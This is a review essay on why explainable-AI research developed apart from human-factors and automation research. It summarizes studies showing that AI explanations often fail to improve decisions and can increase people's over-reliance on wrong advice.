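Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with two widely used tools. One was SHAP, a post-hoc method. The other was a set of charts for a generalized additive model, a type of model that is meant to be readable from the start. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

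$$g(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f_k$ can be a curve of any shape, so a chart can show how the contribution of age, for example, rises and falls over a lifetime.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about the problems they ran into at work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise with US census data from 1994, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole data set. Data scientists often fill in missing values with an average. Here, the model falsely learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be high earners, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

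Eleven people who worked on machine learning at a large technology company, some of them researchers, explored the data with one of the tools and answered questions about it. They received credit for spotting a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion, or said more testing was needed. On average they spotted about 2.5 of the six problems.

Even that figure may overstate how well people did. The questions nearly gave away the two problems that most people noticed, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today. The other four were hidden in the data, and a tool that helps people understand a model ought to reveal them. People noticed these four 11 times out of a possible 44: four people noticed the spike at 38, three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, three questioned some arbitrary categories of working hours, and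 one noticed that several labels for government employees meant the same thing.

The participants rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Sarter and Woods had found the same combination of confidence and misunderstanding in airline pilots. Kaur and colleagues themselves used the terms "misuse" and "disuse", which come from automation research. Most participants misused the tools by taking the charts at face value, and two stopped using them because they expected something clearer.

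The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The main results were:

- People were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable whether the charts were real or scrambled. They did have less confidence in the underlying model when the charts were scrambled.
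- About two-thirds of participants leaned towards thinking the model was ready to use, and scrambling the charts made no significant difference to this.
- Only 5.6 percent could accurately say what the scores meant in a chart explaining a single prediction, and 1.9 percent could do so for a chart of the whole model. About half did not understand the charts at all.
- Those who used the readable model answered questions about the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort.

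People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but even some experienced participants relied on intuition and barely examined the explanations. Knowing the mathematics seems to help, as Miller and colleagues would have predicted, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

No group worked without either tool, so the study cannot show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults. The participants were also mostly unfamiliar with the census data, and someone who had worked with it for months might have noticed the 38-year-olds immediately. Survey respondents may have wanted to deploy the model just because it was accurate. Some of the researchers had helped develop the readable model's charts, which did better, although they had published their planned comparisons in advance.

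The results suggest that "for themselves" was too broad a description of whom XAI researchers were building for. The tools suited people who already understood SHAP values and their limits, and many working data scientists did not. Kaur and colleagues recommended that specialists in human-computer interaction work with machine-learning researchers from the start, not just evaluate a tool at the end.

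Another group tried a remedy close to the one Miller and colleagues proposed. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a tool that presents its reasons as evidence for or against a conclusion, a design based on how people explain things to each other. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried it on a practical task. Most of them could answer questions with it, although they struggled with background concepts such as how probable each outcome was before any evidence was considered. The study had so few participants, and no rival tool to compare, that it can't show that drawing on social science produced a better explanation. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need a well-designed tutorial, much as DARPA's teams had found with players of strategy games.

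## Why the two fields stayed apart

Citations are a better guide to which other fields XAI researchers read than surveys of user studies, which show how often those researchers tested their explanations on people.

### A map without automation

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) mapped research on explanation by looking at which papers later researchers cited together. They approached the subject from HCI, starting with 104 papers they already considered important and adding 261 from Scopus, which they found with keywords such as "explainable", "interpretable", "black box" and "transparency". After removing irrelevant papers, they had a core of 289 and used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cited it.

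The mapping software pulled two core papers closer together the more often later papers cited both. If 50 papers cite both a study of recommender systems and a study of smart homes, those two studies end up near each other. Abdul and colleagues marked off 28 clusters on the resulting map and grouped them into nine research communities. They also used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together, to work out what each community wrote about. The main results were:

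- Research on recommender systems, software agents and devices that respond to their surroundings formed a dense center. These researchers borrowed from one another and put a lot of emphasis on testing with real users.
- Research on interpretable machine learning and on algorithmic fairness had developed mostly on its own. These researchers mainly validated their work on commonly available data sets.
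- Recent work on interpretable machine learning had few links to older work on explaining expert systems.
- Interaction design was a long way from cognitive psychology, which Abdul and colleagues found curious, since HCI researchers usually borrow freely from other fields.

None of the nine communities is about automation. The article's 187 references include nothing by Sheridan, Endsley, Sarter and Woods, or Lee and See. The clearest human-factors reference is Dzindolet and colleagues' 2003 study of trust in automated aids, which the LIME paper also cites. Abdul and colleagues also mention automated vehicles in one sentence, citing a book by Norman.

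The search partly explains this, because a paper about autopilot modes would probably not have "interpretable" or "black box" among its keywords. But Abdul and colleagues also added papers when a topic they expected, such as the psychology of explanation, was missing. They apparently did not expect automation, and they do not list it among the fields they left out. The map therefore can't show how far XAI was from human factors, but it does show that HCI researchers could survey the whole subject of explanation without noticing that automation was missing.

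A newer map has a better chance of catching human-factors papers. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started with 5,119 XAI papers and added any other paper that cited, or was cited by, at least two of them. This gave them 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. An algorithm sorted the papers into research areas, and Cunningham and Greene measured the contact between areas $i$ and $j$ as

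$$p_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of citations from papers in } i \text{ to papers in } j}{n_i \, n_j}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of papers in the two areas. If an area of 50 papers makes 100 citations to an area of 100 papers, then $p_{ij}$ is 100 out of a possible 5,000, or 2 percent.

Cunningham and Greene found that computer science, statistics and psychology had been central to the literature between 2000 and 2010, but that current XAI research made only limited use of them. Researchers in computer vision, for example, relied more on recently popular topics. This could be because researchers in most fields cite recent work more than old work, and Cunningham and Greene had no other field for comparison. They also did not report human factors separately, so any human-factors papers are probably spread across psychology, engineering and computer science. They finished collecting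 data in November 2023, and there seems to be no comparable study from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the pattern has changed.

### Six proposed causes

Citation maps can show a gap but not what caused it. Six explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors studied automation with a known logic, which learned models lack | More contact over rule-based AI than over neural networks | Inference |
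| HCI split from human factors in the 1980s | AI researchers who want help with users go to HCI | Researchers describe the split, but its effect on XAI is partly an inference |
| Machine-learning venues reward quick automatic measurements | Few user studies in machine learning, more in fields with other venues | Critics describe the pattern, but the role of venues is an inference |
| The fields used different words for similar things | Contact mainly where the words overlap | Inference |
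| Research on AI explanation lapsed after the 1980s | New papers seldom build on old ones | Researchers describe the lapse, but its effect on contact with human factors is an inference |
| Human factors offered verbal theories and small studies | Formulas and questionnaires spread, while general principles do not | Inference |

### Automation with a known logic

The designers of an autopilot can print its rules in a manual, so when Sarter and Woods asked pilots how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, they could compare the pilots' answers with the correct one. Researchers who study a learned model often have no correct answer to check a user's mental model against, because even the model's developers may not know when it will fail. The Charles River team got a clear result with StarCraft II partly because the team had planted faults that it could describe in a sentence.

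The timing fits this explanation, since human-factors researchers studied AI in the 1980s, when it ran on written rules. But if the split depended on whether a system's logic was known, researchers who build readable models should have stayed in contact with the older work. Abdul and colleagues' map instead places rule lists and additive models in the same community as methods for explaining deep networks, with few links to expert systems.

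Human factors researchers also studied crews and teams, not just machines with known rules, and nobody can write out all the rules that a first officer follows. In their review for DARPA, Mueller and colleagues describe research on how teams coordinate by maintaining "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions that members share. By 2005, researchers had extended this work from people to machines. A display can show where drone 3 is going to fly even if nobody knows how the drone reaches its decisions. Not knowing a model's logic makes it much harder to answer "Why did it do that?" but is less of an obstacle to answering "What is it doing?"

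### The split between human-computer interaction and human factors

HCI researchers formed their main professional group, SIGCHI, in 1982. The Human Factors Society co-sponsored the group's first conference in 1983 but none of the later ones. Many of the cognitive psychologists who led HCI wanted some distance from human factors. In an influential 1983 book, Card, Moran and Newell wrote that the user "is not an operator" and that people communicate with a computer instead of operating it.

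*AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) reports that the researchers around SIGCHI concentrated on discretionary use, by people who could choose a different product or none at all, while human-factors researchers concentrated on people whose jobs required them to use a system. The two groups so came to use different methods. A human-factors researcher typically trained the participants and then ran a controlled experiment that could detect small effects. An HCI researcher often watched a few people try a product for the first time and looked for big problems. Chignell's *Building Effective & Ergonomic Human-AI Interaction*, a lecture at the University of Texas, similarly contrasts users with operators and voluntary with required use.

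The difference matters for someone like the drone operator, who can't switch to another product and may use this one every day for years. A short test with first-time users could reveal that the battery reading is hard to find, but it would not reveal what she still misunderstands after 1,000 hours, the kind of problem Sarter and Woods found in pilots.

When people in XAI wanted help with users, they seem to have turned to HCI. DARPA did so in its requirements for developer teams, and Doshi-Velez and Kim did so for examples of good evaluation.

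However, the split does not explain why so few AI researchers looked for help at all, and they might have ignored a single combined field too. Grudin writes mainly about the distance between AI and HCI, which he attributes partly to competition for money and students. HCI grew when AI funding fell and struggled when it rose. In 2018, Abdul and colleagues still found that AI research on explanation and HCI research on explanation were relatively isolated from each other.

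The split also makes citations harder to count, because SIGCHI's meeting is still called the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, cites papers from that conference and from the annual meeting of the older society, now called the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. A search of its references for "human factors" would count both.

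The two fields show signs of moving closer. In *Getting Back Together*, Iglar, Simkute and colleagues (2024) called on them to work together on AI, and an article in *Communications of the ACM* recommended drawing on decades of research from both. A recent HCI textbook has a chapter, *Automation*, that treats the uses and trade-offs of automation as a central problem in HCI.

### What machine-learning venues reward

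Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that automatic measurements are tempting because experiments with people are expensive. If conferences accept both kinds of evidence equally readily, most researchers will choose automatic measurements.

The published papers are consistent with this. Suh and colleagues found that researchers who proposed a method without testing it on people almost always reported how well the algorithm performed, sometimes with a few examples of its output. Some argued their method was explainable by design and so did not need an experiment. Others treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language. Among the communities Abdul and colleagues mapped, researchers on recommender systems and smart homes, who often published at HCI conferences, tested with users much more than machine-learning researchers did.

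Researchers who knew about the problem do not seem to have run tests on people more often than others did. Only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined cited the 2017 warning by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg about researchers building explanations for themselves. Six of those 11 reported tests on people, about the same proportion as in the whole group, though 11 papers are too few to settle the question.

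This evidence shows what researchers published, but not what reviewers rewarded. Comparing acceptance rates for similar papers with and without user studies would be better evidence. Incentives can explain the shortage of experiments much better than the neglect of theories, because a user study is expensive, while reading Lee and See takes an afternoon and citing them takes one line.

### Different words for similar things

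Human-factors researchers write about operators, automation and misuse, while XAI researchers write about users, models and over-reliance. Someone who searches for work on "explainable agents" will find little about "mode awareness", even though both concern whether a person knows what a machine is doing. Abdul and colleagues' search probably missed human-factors research for this reason.

Trust is an important term in both fields, and several XAI papers cite human-factors research about it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* cites Dzindolet and colleagues, and *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) cites Lee and See. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of saliency maps, both cite a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley on the use and misuse of automation. These four examples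 fit the explanation, but nobody has counted whether XAI papers cite research on trust more often than research on other topics, such as supervisory control.

Two fields can also share a vocabulary and still have little contact. Cunningham and Greene used a regression model to predict how often two research areas should cite each other, based on the similarity of their texts and of their citation patterns with other areas. Some of the pairs that cited each other far less than predicted were groups working on the same or similar subjects, such as medical images.

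However, this method is poorly suited to finding the gap between XAI and human factors. Two areas that describe similar problems in different words would have a low predicted citation rate, so the model would not flag them.

### A broken line of memory

Mueller and colleagues' "explainability winter" suggests a simpler reason. Human-factors researchers such as Woods and Roth had studied expert systems, so an AI researcher who followed up the old work on explanation would have come across their research. If AI researchers forgot the old work on explanation, they would have lost track of the human-factors research too.

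AI lost a lot of people. According to Grudin, attendance at the main American AI conference peaked at between 4,000 and 5,000 from 1986 to 1988, fell below 2,000 in 1991, and was slightly under 1,000 when he was writing. Support for graduate students and people looking for jobs in AI dropped sharply through the 1990s.

But the break seems to have come later than this account implies. Abdul and colleagues found that methods from the mid-2000s for explaining classifiers were more closely tied to expert-systems research than newer papers on interpretable machine learning were. That was the middle of the supposed winter, when at least some researchers still remembered the older work. The connection weakened when interest revived, probably because deep learning brought in many newcomers who had never read about expert systems. Abdul and colleagues also suggest two other possible reasons, that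 the old methods were obsolete or that the new researchers had different problems to solve.

From the 1990s onward, researchers kept extracting readable rules from trained neural networks, which is close to what XAI researchers later set out to do. Cunningham and Greene traced this work as a distinct area up to 2020, yet Abdul and colleagues found it isolated from the newer research. Because the work was still appearing, a gap in time can't explain why researchers overlooked it.

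Human-factors research had no comparable interruption. Lee and See's review of trust was published in 2004 and was easy to find when interest in explanation returned. Forgetting the work of the 1980s may have removed one way for explainable AI researchers to discover human factors, but they had others.

### Theories that engineers could not compute

Mueller and colleagues list ten rules, drawn from research on teams, for an intelligent agent that works with people. The agent should be predictable and directable, signal its status and intentions, and help manage its teammates' attention. An engineer could agree with all ten rules and still not know what to program. To train a drone to be predictable, she would need a measure of how easily people can predict its behavior, and the obvious way to get one is to ask people for predictions after every change to the software.

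The experiments were hard to use as well. Designers could learn a lot about one aircraft from Sarter and Woods's simulator study, but 20 pilots' answers are not a data set for training a model. Mueller and colleagues also criticize their fellow human-factors researchers for often looking at AI from only a few angles, such as transparency or trust treated as a single state. They add that most studies of mental models gave little or no detail about how the researchers had elicited those models.

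If this was the obstacle, XAI researchers should have adopted the parts of human factors that were ready to use, and to some extent they did. The Oregon State team used the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire and the Army's after-action review procedure. DARPA's psychologists, meanwhile, never produced the computational model of explanation that developers could have optimized.

The best evidence against this cause is that XAI researchers did turn another verbal theory into algorithms. According to *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), the approach in Miller's review of how people explain things became so popular that researchers put significant effort into algorithms for causal explanations. It helped that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already published, in 2005, a formal account of causes based on counterfactuals.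 Abdul and colleagues found that counterfactuals were the link between research on causality and the psychology of explanation. "Observability" had no equally familiar formula. A verbal theory can therefore spread in machine learning if someone can match it to mathematics that researchers already know.

### Automated driving and robotics

Many of these obstacles also applied to robotics and automated driving, where engineers use learned models and have their own technical vocabulary. Human-factors researchers still became involved early, because the engineers had to answer questions about people. For example, if a car hands control back to its driver, its designers have to decide how many seconds of warning to give, which they can learn from an experiment in a driving simulator but not from the software. Kraus and colleagues' account of calibrated trust comes from this kind of research on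 automated driving.

In robotics, a similar question was how many robots one person could supervise. During the 2000s, computer scientists working on robot teams estimated this with a measure called fan-out:

$$\mathrm{FO} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

The neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person needs to deal with it. If each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, she can supervise 120/30 + 1 = 5 drones.

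Human-factors researchers added to the formula the time a robot spends waiting because its supervisor has lost track of the situation. If the operator takes 20 seconds to work out what a drone is doing before she can help it, the result becomes 120/50 + 1 = 3.4, and five drones are too many. This puts situation awareness into a formula that engineers can use and makes the value of an explanation measurable. A display that cut the 20 seconds to 5 would raise the limit to about 4.4.

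Someone has to supervise the robots while they run, so their designers have to consider that person early. Much XAI research has instead focused on explaining finished outputs, such as an image label or a loan decision. A researcher can explain these without knowing who will read the explanation or how busy they will be.

Even in driving, the contact did not extend to all research on explanation. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* notes that researchers had worked on algorithms for explaining agents trained by trial and error, but had largely left the human side unexplored. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 25 papers on explaining such agents, 17 of which had no user testing. The comparison suggests that a shared task brings researchers together only on the parts that the task forces them to share. It is a rough comparison, however, because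 cars and robots can injure people, which gives companies and regulators their own reasons to pay for human-factors research.

### Whether the separation is overstated

Some of the people most closely associated with human factors and HCI were publishing with AI researchers in the 1970s, so a lack of early contact does not explain any later separation between XAI and human factors. Norman, Terry Winograd and others wrote a 1977 paper in *Artificial Intelligence* about a program that held conversations. In 1984, *AI Magazine* published an article on Steamer, a simulation that trained people to run a ship's steam plant by letting them inspect its workings. In 1987, Roth, Bennett and Woods studied technicians using an expert system.

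Money was also available for joint work. Grudin writes that in the 1980s the US and British governments, the main customers for AI products, funded considerable research on the human factors of expert systems and speech recognition. Few people used these products by choice. In one of its largest AI programs of the period, DARPA promised a "pilot's associate", which would have put AI in the cockpit, where human-factors researchers had the most experience.

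*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman, is one of the best modern examples of contact between the two fields. It appeared early in DARPA's program and cites work on automation surprises, on complacency among people who use imperfect automation, and on joint cognitive systems. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues drew on automation research and cognitive systems engineering for their design principles.

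These examples show that the two fields had some contact, but they are weaker evidence that human factors changed what most XAI researchers did. DARPA had hired the psychologists Hoffman, Mueller and Klein to bring in this knowledge, so their reference lists are a poor guide to what machine-learning researchers were reading.

The earlier contact also depended heavily on government support. Many human-factors researchers took part in the first conference on intelligent user interfaces in 1993, and Grudin attributes their participation to government investment. DARPA had already begun cutting its AI funding by then. The conference did not meet again until 1997, by which time the balance had shifted from human factors towards AI.

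## Whether machine-learning explanations helped people decide

The separation between the fields may have led XAI researchers to spend time on experiments that rediscovered what automation researchers already knew. By 2003, automation researchers had shown that people often follow wrong advice from a machine, and that telling them why the machine makes mistakes can increase their reliance on it. XAI researchers published some of their largest experiments on the same problem between 2018 and 2021.

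### What automation researchers knew by 2003

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as relying on it too little. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues added in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that relying on an aid is misuse only when a person would do better to ignore it, so the same person can misuse an aid in one case and disuse it in the next.

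Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's cue instead of looking at the evidence. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched several gauges for readings in the red. Half also had a computerized monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

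The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events in the flights and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. On average they thought the monitor was about 82 percent reliable, when it was actually 94 percent reliable, so their errors did not come from overrating it.

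Even so, the group with the monitor responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because it did much better on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly. When the monitor was wrong, it led people to make errors that the unaided group hardly ever made. The abstract of the 1999 article says that the unaided group did better, which presumably refers to those events.

Skitka's group then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" next to each instruction or telling students during training that they had to check. Training students specifically about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

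The order in which people saw the advice also seemed to matter. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2001, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some students saw a program's verdict before they decided. Their estimated probability of error was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they were more likely to accept a wrong verdict than to reject a right one. Other students saw the verdict only after deciding. The researchers later offered them cafeteria coupons for correct answers and let them choose whether their own answers or the program's would count. Of those who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own. The researchers measured reliance differently in the two cases, so the comparison is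 suggestive at best.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) added an explanation to this kind of task. In three studies, students initially trusted the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation also increased trust and reliance when neither was warranted.

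This explanation described the aid's weaknesses in general, whereas methods such as LIME explain one output at a time. But Mueller and colleagues later put explanations of why a system fails at the top of their scorecard, so the finding is a warning about the kind of explanation human-factors researchers themselves favored.

### How more over-reliance can raise the score

The students in Dzindolet's study relied more on both good and bad decision aids. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy could mistake this for success, as an invented example shows.

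Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person accepts 70 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one. The table compares this starting point with the effects of two explanations. The first makes the person 20 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. The second makes the person 20 points less likely to accept a wrong answer and doesn't change how often they accept right ones.

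| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Score of the pair, out of 100 | 68 | 80 | 72 |

The persuasive explanation produces the higher score, although the person catches fewer of the AI's errors. Together, the person and the AI do exactly as well as the AI would have done alone, or as anyone would do by accepting all of its answers.

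More generally, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. The pair's accuracy is

$$S = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If an explanation raises both $r$ and $w$ by $d$, accuracy changes by $(2a-1)\,d$. This is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so almost any explanation that persuades people to follow such an AI will appear to help.

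Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the persuasive explanation leads people to reject 16 fewer correct answers but accept four more wrong ones. It does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A drone operator who accepts a false "nobody here" may leave someone on a roof, while one who rejects a correct "nobody here" loses a few minutes on a second pass.

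### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw its formula. The simpler version was

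$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The formula leaves out the number of bedrooms, which the researchers exploited by inventing a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone looking at the formula could, in principle, see that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000.

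In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a more complicated model, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

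In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistake. The researchers suspected that people who were busy with the formula had overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. Those who were warned corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect. Among those who weren't warned, the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake.

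In situation-awareness terms, the warning helped people perceive the problem, while the formula was meant to help them understand it. Few people will use an explanation to detect a problem if they have not noticed the unusual fact it depends on.

The participants were members of the public using one simple kind of model, and the invented apartment had no true price. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw a formula were the least accurate.

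### Comparing explanations with a confidence score

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight of these and points out that in every one the AI would have done better alone. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent of the time with the AI and its explanations, while the AI was right 87.0 percent of the time. As in the invented example, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

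Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, and after screening had about 100 in each condition. In two tasks, workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the AI was right on about 84 percent of them. The third used questions from the US law school admission test, and the AI was right on 65 percent of those. Every group with an AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some groups also saw explanations, which for the reviews were words that LIME picked out or phrases that one of the researchers chose.

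People working alone on the beer reviews were right 82 percent of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw LIME's explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88 percent of the time. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

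The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explanations made people about 5 percentage points more accurate. Most people working alone got these reviews right, and the researchers suggest that people using the AI learned to rely on it less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

The explanations written by a person worked no better than LIME's, so the problem was not just the algorithm's choice of reasons. People still liked having explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the version people liked most found the AI helpful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. One of the researchers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, had helped introduce LIME four years earlier.

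### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people weren't reading explanations closely enough to catch errors. They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. One group saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw how confident it was. A second group first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click to ask for the suggestion. A third group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people. Researchers call obstacles like those given to the second group "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where one example is a pause before a diagnosis.

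| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient far less often than people with no help. Cognitive forcing closed less than half of this gap. It also did not improve the overall score, which implies that people who caught more of the AI's mistakes also rejected more of its good advice. People found the versions with cognitive forcing more complex to use, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them than those who don't.

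No group in the experiment saw the AI's suggestions without an explanation, so the drop from 49 to 8 percent is the effect of suggestions and explanations together. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that explanations cause over-reliance, but it does show that an explanation did not protect people from bad advice.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* reviews this literature and concludes that explanations have had little effect on decisions. It describes a study in which expert board-game players mostly ignored an AI assistant's recommendations and the reasons for them. But Miller lists three studies with better results. In one, Leichtmann and colleagues (2022) sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that identified edible and poisonous species. People who saw which parts of a picture had influenced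 the app, along with similar examples, made better choices than people who saw only its identifications, and their trust was better calibrated.

An explanation may help most when it makes the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with mazes in experiments involving 731 people. In difficult mazes, people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's route easier to check. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could check the route without them. This would also explain why highlighted words helped so little with beer reviews, since people still have to read a review to know whether it is positive.

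Results are harder to interpret when researchers do not assign people to see different explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people answering questions with help from a virtual agent, found that explainability correlated with performance and trust. But participants saw a running tally of their scores before they rated the agents, so those who did well may have given the explanations some of the credit.

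Explanations also helped the StarCraft players in DARPA's program. Unlike participants in most of these experiments, the players had time to learn about consistent faults before they had to act on what they had learned.

### Averages over many experiments

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) statistically combined the results of many experiments. They found that people performed better with AI that provided explanations than with no AI, but found no significant difference between AI with explanations and the same kind of AI without them. The improvement over working without AI could therefore have come entirely from the AI's advice.

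Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

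An average effect of zero can hide real effects, since the benefit of explanations that helped people judge mushrooms may be offset by the harm of explanations that misled people on another task. The meta-analyses also group very different methods together as "explanations". They are strong evidence against expecting explanations to help in general, but weaker evidence about any particular explanation.

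### Explanations from language models

Language models avoid the problem of unreadable charts by explaining their answers in fluent sentences, but people can still rely on them too much. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

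Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

The effect of contradictions is encouraging because it means some people read the explanations and used what they found. But a better model will probably contradict itself less often, including when it is wrong. Higher accuracy also makes the problem harder to see in an overall score. If the AI in the invented example were right 95 times out of 100, the persuasive explanation would raise the pair's score by 18 points, even though the person would catch two of the AI's five errors instead of three.

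### Whether human-factors research would have prevented the disappointment

Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, argues that XAI techniques have not been effective in practice and that designers should use established findings from human factors and cognitive psychology. It does not follow that XAI researchers would have avoided this problem by reading the older work.

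There is some evidence that explainable AI research developed apart from human-factors science. Buçinca and colleagues wrote that they knew of no intervention designed to reduce over-reliance on AI that had been shown to work, but Skitka's group had tested several with a computerized aid about two decades earlier, and one had partly succeeded. The problem that Bansal and colleagues found in earlier studies also had a precedent. In 1985, Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that the settings that make an automated aid most accurate alone do not always make it most useful to the person working with it. Some of this research had also reached readers outside psychology journals. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, covered Skitka's experiment.

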